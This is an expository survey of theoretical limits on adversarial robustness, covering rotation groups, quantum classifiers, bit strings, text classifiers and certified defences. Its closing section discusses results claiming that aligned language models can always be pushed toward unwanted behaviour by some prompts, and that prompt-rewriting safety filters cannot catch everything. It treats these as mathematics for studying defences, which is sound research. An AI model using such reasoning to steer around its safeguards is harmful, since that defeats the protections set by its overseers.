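Dohmatob's theorem applies to a single space. A Lévy family is a sequence of spaces in which the concentration function at any fixed distance tends to zero. In the normal Lévy families described earlier, this function falls exponentially with the dimension.

Whether a sequence of spaces is a normal Lévy family can depend on the distance used. Unit cubes of increasing dimension n form one under Euclidean distance divided by √n, but not under ℓ∞ distance, because in every dimension a fraction 0.5 − ε of the cube lies farther than ε from the half where the first coordinate is below 0.5.

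The rotation groups are a less familiar example. A rotation of N-dimensional space is an N × N matrix, and the Hilbert–Schmidt distance between two rotations is the Euclidean distance between their lists of N² entries. The Haar distribution is the uniform distribution over rotations. Two rotations drawn from it are almost always about √(2N) apart.

The group's Ricci curvature is (N − 2)/4, so Dohmatob's theorem applies with σ = 2/√(N − 2). For N = 100, at least half of all rotations lie within 0.85 of any error set that makes up 1% of the group, while the typical distance between two rotations is 14. For N = 10,000, these distances are 0.084 and 141. The distance to an error therefore shrinks as N grows, both in absolute terms and relative to the typical distance.

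### Quantum classifiers and random states

The state of n qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, is a list of d = 2ⁿ complex numbers whose squared magnitudes add up to 1. It is therefore a point on a sphere with 2d real coordinates, or about two million for 20 qubits. A quantum classifier performs some operation on copies of the state, measures them, and chooses a label based on whether the average result is above a threshold.

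Liu and Wittek (2019), in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, use this growth in dimension to argue that quantum classifiers are extremely fragile. They produce a random state by applying a random element of SU(d), the complex counterpart of the rotation group, to a fixed starting state. The groups SU(d) form a normal Lévy family with a concentration function of at most √2 exp(−db²/4).

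The tolerable perturbation in Hilbert–Schmidt distance therefore shrinks like 1/√d. Liao, Convy and colleagues (2020), in *Robust in Practice*, give the bound in a form that follows directly from the concentration function. To keep a robust accuracy of γ with an ordinary error rate a, the perturbation can be at most

(2/√d) × [√ln(√2/a) + √ln(√2/γ)].

For a = 1% and γ = 50%, this is 0.20 for 10 qubits and 0.0063 for 20. Two random elements of the group are typically about 45 apart for 10 qubits and 1,450 apart for 20.

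These distances compare whole operations, while the adversary alters a single state. A common measure for states is the trace distance, the largest difference between two states in the probability of any measurement outcome. It is at most 1, and two random states of many qubits are nearly that far apart. Lévy's theorem for the sphere implies that half of all random states lie within a trace distance of about 1.64/√d of any error set of 1%:

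| Qubits | Dimension d | Half of random states lie within |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.051 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.0016 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 0.00000005 |

Liu and Wittek obtain a much smaller distance between states. They conclude that the fidelity, which for two such states is 1 minus the squared trace distance, must stay within about 1/d² of 1. Liao and colleagues likewise give a rate of 1/2ⁿ, or 1/d, for random states.

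A simple classifier shows that this rate is too fast for trace distance. Suppose a measurement has d outcomes, and the classifier errs when one particular outcome has a probability above 4.6/d. It then errs on about 1% of random states, and the outcome's median probability is 0.69/d. Moving a median state into the error set takes a trace distance of about 1.3/√d, which lowers the fidelity by about 1.7/d. The 1/d² rate describes the average effect of a changed operation over all input states, but the adversary can concentrate the change on one state. The tolerable trace distance therefore halves with every two added qubits rather than every one.

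The correction also reduces the number of copies needed to check for tampering. In Liu and Wittek's scenario, Alice asks Bob, whom she doesn't trust, to prepare copies of the state she wants to classify. She tests some of them by estimating their fidelity to the correct state. Liu and Wittek calculate that she needs on the order of d⁴ copies. If the required precision is 1/d instead of 1/d², the same method needs on the order of d² copies, or a trillion for 20 qubits. This number still grows exponentially with the number of qubits, so checking the inputs could still cancel the speed advantage of a quantum algorithm, as Liu and Wittek warn.

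Random states are hard to classify even without an adversary. Suppose the label depends on whether the first qubit is more likely to give 1 than 0. For a random state of 10 qubits, the probability of 1 differs from one half by only about 0.016, and moving the median state by a trace distance of about 0.01 is enough to change its label. Estimating a difference in probability this small takes about a thousand copies of the state, and for 50 qubits it takes about 10¹⁵. With a realistic number of copies, a classifier would be close to guessing on this task.

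### Quantum states that encode real data

Liao and colleagues object that practical tasks don't use random states. They also question the assumption that every state has a true label, since a perturbed image may no longer correspond to any real scene. They therefore use the prediction-change definition, which doesn't need true labels.

In their main example, each pixel value u between 0 and 1 sets the state of one qubit:

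cos(πu/2)|0⟩ + sin(πu/2)|1⟩.

A picture with n pixels becomes a state in a space of 2ⁿ dimensions, but these states form a set of only n dimensions. If a smooth generator produces them from Gaussian latent vectors, much as Fawzi and colleagues assumed for ordinary images, the upper limit on robustness falls only like 1/√n in trace distance. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, 1/√n is 0.036, while the rate for random states, 2^(−n/2), is about 10⁻¹¹⁸.

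The encoding helps to explain the difference. The states encoding two pictures u and v have a fidelity of Πcos²(π(uᵢ − vᵢ)/2), which for small changes is about exp(−π²‖u − v‖²/4). Their trace distance therefore depends almost entirely on the Euclidean distance between the pictures. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.01 gives a trace distance of 0.42. An adversary limited to a trace distance of 10⁻¹¹⁸ could not meaningfully change the picture.

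Their result weakens the argument that quantum classifiers must be fragile, but it doesn't prove that they are robust, because it is an upper limit on robustness and a particular classifier can be far below it. An adversary who intercepts the quantum state can also replace it with one that encodes no picture. Liao and colleagues propose a modification to the classifier that guarantees some robustness to these unrestricted attacks.

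If the adversary changes the picture before the computer encodes it, the quantum classifier is a function from pictures to labels, like any other classifier. Liao and colleagues point out that limits proved for every classifier then apply to it. Using a quantum computer does not remove a conflict between two classes of pictures, and the huge dimension of its state space adds no new limit.

*Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (2023) concludes that designers should consider robustness when they choose an encoding. Liao and colleagues also describe encodings with more than two levels per pixel. With ten levels, a small change to a picture produces about three times the trace distance it does with a qubit. An adversary limited to a fixed trace distance can therefore change the picture only about a third as much, but the choice of distance doesn't affect an adversary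 who edits the picture directly. A robustness figure for a quantum classifier means little unless we know whether the adversary acts on the picture or on the encoded state.

The same paper calls for tests on common datasets and on real quantum hardware, whose noise may reduce vulnerability. Noise can't improve the optimal robust error for a given set of encoded states, because a classifier could add the same noise itself. Noise could still make a particular classifier harder to fool.

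## Bit strings, text and prompts

A bit or a word can't change slightly, so an adversary who alters text is usually limited to a certain number of changes. The simplest count is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings of equal length differ. Concentration of measure also occurs under this distance if the symbols in different positions are independent. Changing a small share of the symbols in a long string is then enough to turn most inputs into misclassified ones. Words in real text aren't independent, however, and the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed.

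### Uniform bit strings

Suppose all strings of 1,000 bits are equally likely. The number of 1s in a random string has mean 500 and standard deviation 15.8, and two random strings typically differ in about 500 positions.

Harper proved in 1966 that, among sets of equal size, Hamming balls have the smallest neighbourhoods. A Hamming ball contains all strings within a given number of flips of some centre. A ball centred on the string of all zeros, with a probability of 1%, contains the strings with at most about 463 ones. With 37 flips, an adversary can reach this ball from any string with at most about 500 ones, and half of all strings fit that description. By Harper's theorem, at least half of all strings lie within 37 flips of an error for any other error set of the same probability.

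Diochnos and colleagues turned this into limits for every classifier, using a refinement by Nigmatullin that bounds how many new strings each additional flip brings within reach. For a classifier with 1% error on strings of n bits, they obtained these upper bounds:

| Quantity | For large n | For every n | Large-n value at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips that put half of all strings within reach of an error | 1.17√n | 1.52√n | 37 |
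| Flips that put 99% within reach | 2.34√n | 3.04√n | 74 |
| Mean distance to the nearest error | 1.17√n | 1.53√n | 37 |

For large n, the values equal those of the Gaussian inequality multiplied by √n/2, the standard deviation of the number of 1s. At 1,000 bits, 37 flips is 7% of the typical distance between two strings. At 20 bits, the same formula gives about 5 flips, which is half the typical distance. At 100,000 bits, it gives 370 flips, which is less than 1%.

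Relying on one position can protect a classifier against an ℓ∞ adversary but not under Hamming distance, because a single change can replace the symbol completely. If a classifier errs exactly on the strings that begin with seven 1s, its error rate is 0.8%, and the mean distance to an error is only 3.5 flips, regardless of string length.

### How the definitions diverge

These limits use the error-region definition. Diochnos and colleagues also worked out how far it diverges from the other two on the rules mentioned earlier, which answer "yes" exactly when every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the learned rule lists h bits, the true rule lists c bits, and the rules differ. The mean number of flips the adversary needs is then:

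- **Prediction change:** h/2 + 2⁻ʰ.
- **Corrupted instance:** between h/4 and h + ½.
- **Error region:** between 1/16 of the shorter list's length and that length plus 1.

The shorter list sets the cost of an error because the adversary has to satisfy only one of the two rules.

Diochnos and colleagues tested this on 100-bit strings with FIND-S, a standard algorithm that starts with every bit on its list and removes any bit that is 0 in a positive example. For each number of bits in the true rule, they ran FIND-S 500 times, with 7,232 random examples per run. When the true rule listed 20 bits or more, fewer than one string in 900,000 was positive, so FIND-S almost never received a positive example and therefore kept all 100 bits.

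The learned rule in effect always answered "no". For a true list of 20 bits, its error rate was about one in a million. Changing its prediction took about 50 flips, but reaching an error took only about 10. Harper's theorem would allow a mean distance of about 24 flips at this error rate, so the errors were much closer than concentration requires.

For true lists of up to eight bits, FIND-S learned the exact rule, so its error-region robustness was infinite. About four bit flips were still enough to change its answer on an eight-bit list.

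A second algorithm searched for rules with at most eight bits by adding, removing or swapping one bit at a time. The list it found was never longer than the true one, and for true lists of 20 bits or more all three definitions gave about four flips. The FIND-S rule therefore looks 12 times as robust as this one by prediction change, but two and a half times as robust by the error-region definition for a true list of 20 bits.

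### Products of any alphabet

The same kind of limit holds for words if they are independent. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that the mean Hamming distance from a random string of n symbols to any set of probability a is at most

√(n ln(1/a) / 2).

The size of the vocabulary doesn't matter, and each position can have its own distribution.

To prove the bound, let f(x) be the Hamming distance from x to the set, and let M be its mean. Changing one word changes f by at most 1. By McDiarmid's inequality, such a function of n independent variables falls b or more below its mean with probability at most exp(−2b²/n). On the set, f is zero, which is M below the mean, so a ≤ exp(−2M²/n). Solving for M gives the bound.

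A related inequality by Talagrand bounds the distance within which 99% of strings must lie. For texts made of independent words, the two results give:

| Words | Mean distance to a 1% error set | As a share of the text | 99% of texts lie within | Mean distance if the error rate is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 34% | 14 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% | 96 | 83 |
| 100,000 | 480 | 0.48% | 960 | 831 |

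The limit is not very informative for short texts. Replacing 7 words out of 20 can turn a sentence into an entirely different one, so an error at that distance is unsurprising. In a text of 100,000 words, the length of a novel, replacing an average of about one word in 200 is enough to reach an error.

A better proof couldn't improve the bound much. Suppose we can divide the vocabulary into two equally common groups, and a classifier errs on the 1% of texts with the fewest words from the first group. This is the same problem as for uniform bit strings, and the mean distance to an error is 37 words for texts of 1,000 words. The best possible bound therefore lies between 37 and 48.

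The bound also applies to Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. Hamming distance counts only replacements, so the Levenshtein distance never exceeds it.

### Words are not independent

Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, measured the mutual information between the two halves of a passage, which is the average number of bits that knowing the first half saves in describing the second. It would be zero if words were independent. They estimated it from the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, gives to the second half with and without the first. In Wikipedia articles and books published before 1919, mutual information grew as a power of the passage's length over thousands of tokens (words or word fragments).

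Grammar shows a similar pattern. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) found that the mutual information between two words' parts of speech falls as a power law with the distance between the words, more slowly than exponential decay.

These measurements show that the premise is false, but not how much this weakens the conclusion. Suppose the second half of every 1,000-word text copies the first, whose 500 words are independent. The mutual information between the halves is as large as it can be, yet repeating McDiarmid's argument raises the bound on the mean distance only from 48 to 68.

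A tiny amount of mutual information can weaken the limit on robustness far more. Suppose 99% of texts are in English and 1% are in Finnish, with independent words within each language. The two halves of a text share only about 0.08 bits of information, which is the language the text is in. But a classifier that errs on exactly the Finnish texts has an error rate of 1%, and turning an English text into one it gets wrong requires replacing nearly every word.

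Error-correcting codes give a more extreme example. One such code contains more than 2⁵⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, any two of which differ in at least 110 positions. Lange and colleagues point out that if the inputs are uniform on a code of this kind, we can label its strings arbitrarily and a classifier can still be robust around each one. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest code string makes no error under any 54 flips. If the inputs are instead uniform over all 1,000-bit strings and a classifier errs on 1% of them, half the inputs are within 37 flips of an error.

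Natural language resembles an error-correcting code in that readers can repair most spelling mistakes. But many texts are one word away from a text with the opposite meaning. Theory alone can't settle how much concentration remains, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues observe about images that violate the premises of the concentration theorems. A search for error sets that grow slowly, like the searches done on photographs, could show how much there is.

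### When distance and meaning disagree

Changing "I would recommend this hotel" to "I would avoid this hotel" takes one replacement and reverses the sentiment. Under the corrupted-instance definition, an adversary who can replace one word can therefore make any classifier wrong about at least one of these two reviews. The conflict graph applies unchanged to texts. If the adversary can replace r words, two texts of different classes conflict when they differ in at most 2r positions. "The food was great" and "The service was awful" therefore also conflict at r = 1, because both can become "The food was awful".

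The argument of Bhagoji and colleagues then gives a limit set by the task. If a fifth of all reviews belonged to separate pairs of this kind, with the two reviews in each pair equally likely, every classifier would have a robust error of at least 10%. As in the brightness task, though, the new label is correct for the altered input, so we would learn little from this limit about the quality of the classifiers.

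As with images, a finite sample would understate this limit, because a collection of reviews seldom contains both members of a conflicting pair.

Texts with the same meaning can also be far apart. "The committee rejected the plan" and "The plan was turned down by the committee" have few words in the same positions. Adding one word at the start of a long text shifts all the others, so nearly every position changes even though the word-level Levenshtein distance is 1.

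Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) note in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* that exponentially many token sequences decode to the same string of bytes. Two prompts to a language model can therefore look the same to a reader but differ in most of their tokens. A robustness guarantee that covers only changes to a few tokens doesn't apply to such a pair.

Some researchers restrict the adversary to synonyms instead. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) represents each word as a vector, called an embedding, and defines its synonyms as the nearest words within a fixed Euclidean distance. This comes closer to preserving meaning, but words with opposite meanings can also have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts.

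The concentration limit disappears if the adversary can only swap synonyms, even if words are independent. Suppose the vocabulary consists of separate groups of synonyms, and a classifier errs exactly when the first word belongs to certain groups with a total probability of 1%. Swapping synonyms never moves a text into or out of the error set, so the robust error stays at 1% even if the adversary can replace every word.

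### Guarantees for particular text classifiers

Recent work on text has mostly produced certificates for particular classifiers. A certificate for the correct label gives an upper bound on the optimal robust error, while a limit set by the task is a lower bound on that error.

Methods developed for images are hard to apply to text. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, explain that one common method encloses all permitted inputs in a box and checks the whole box. If the adversary can replace any character, the box has to contain every sentence of the same length, so the check always fails. The method also can't handle insertions and deletions, which change the length of the input.

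One method calculates a limit on how much one edit can change the difference between a network's scores for two labels. Dividing the actual difference by this limit gives a number of edits that can't change the answer. On AG-News, a set of news articles, the method verified that the network's answer stays correct for 38.8% of texts after any one-character edit, and for 13.9% after any two.

These numbers reflect the weakness of the networks and the method more than the difficulty of the task. AG-News has four equally common topics, so a classifier that always gives the same answer has a verified accuracy of 25% for any number of edits. The optimal robust error is therefore at most 75%, a tighter bound than the network gives at two edits.

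*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of randomised smoothing that deletes random words from each copy of a text instead of adding noise. If the adversary replaces r words and each word is deleted with probability p, a copy loses all the replaced words with probability pʳ. In that case, the same deletions leave the same words in the altered text as in the original. The share of copies with the original answer can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ.

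If 99% of the copies receive the same label, a deletion rate of 90% certifies that label against up to 6 replacements, and a rate of 99% certifies it against up to 66. Longer texts can stay recognisable after losing a larger share of their words, so Huang and colleagues raise the deletion rate with length. They tested the method on Yelp business reviews, IMDB film reviews, and the detection of spam and unreliable news. On average, the mean certified number of edits was more than 50% higher than with earlier methods, while accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

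They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this corresponds to only four or five more replacements, because each additional replacement multiplies the number of texts by several million.

Dependence between words allows the method to give larger certificates. Suppose ten random words were usually enough to identify the label of a 1,000-word text, so that a deletion rate of 99% certified 66 replacements. If words were independent and the classifier gave two labels equally often, the mean distance to a text with the other label would be at most 37 replacements, so the average certificate could not be 66. Real documents can have larger certificates because their words share a topic.

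*CluCERT* (2025) certifies language-model classifiers against a limited number of token replacements. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for changes that preserve meaning. None of these studies gives a lower bound that holds for every classifier. For natural text, no one has proved a task limit under Hamming, edit or embedding distance, except for the conflicts that arise when the adversary can change the meaning.

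### Impossibility claims with other premises

Several impossibility results seem to describe limits set by the task but depend on the model, the defence or the difficulty of finding a solution. In one that uses Hamming distance, *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue that changing about m input values can make a typical piecewise-linear network with m classes produce any chosen label. In their MNIST experiment, changes to the same 11 pixels could make the network classify a digit as any other digit.

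In their argument, each changed value can grow without limit, which isn't possible for bits or words. The argument also concerns typical networks, so a robust classifier may still exist for some tasks. They describe two regions, one with all values below 1 and the other with all values above 2. Moving between them requires changing every value, so a task with classes like these has a robust classifier.

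*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves, within its mathematical framework, that if a language model gives an unwanted behaviour a probability above zero, some prompts make the behaviour more likely, and longer prompts can raise its probability further. Training that reduces the behaviour without eliminating it therefore leaves the model vulnerable to such prompts. The theorem doesn't require the prompt to be close to an ordinary one, so it sets no limit on robustness to perturbations of a fixed size.

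*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) relies on the limits of formal proof. It argues that a system with one adversarial prompt has infinitely many, because prompts can be any length. Infinitely many adversarial prompts can still be a negligible share of the prompts people write, and their number does not show how far they are from normal use.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study filters that rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model. They assign each prompt a risk score and call it safe if the score is below a threshold. Their theorem, which they checked in the proof language Lean, has three premises:

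- **Connected space:** the prompts form a single continuous space that contains both safe and unsafe prompts.
- **Continuity:** the risk score and the filter's output change continuously with the prompt.
- **Preserved use:** the filter leaves every safe prompt unchanged.

Under these premises, the filter can't make every prompt safe. Some prompt exactly at the threshold is the limit of a sequence of safe prompts. The filter leaves those safe prompts unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves the borderline prompt unchanged. This shows only that one borderline prompt gets through. Showing that some prompts remain clearly unsafe after filtering also requires the risk to rise steeply enough near that prompt.

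Real prompts are strings of separate symbols, which don't form a connected space. Bhatt and colleagues therefore also prove a version for finite sets, in which a filter that makes everything safe must map at least two prompts to the same output. This is a weak restriction, because a filter that replaces every unsafe prompt with one fixed harmless prompt satisfies it and leaves all safe prompts unchanged, although building that filter requires recognising the unsafe prompts. The main result of Bhatt and colleagues also doesn't cover discontinuous filters, changes to the model's training or checks on its output.

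A computational hardness result for language, like the one Bubeck and colleagues proved for their constructed task, would also explain why defences fail. Someone might still find a robust classifier by using knowledge unavailable to the algorithms the result covers.
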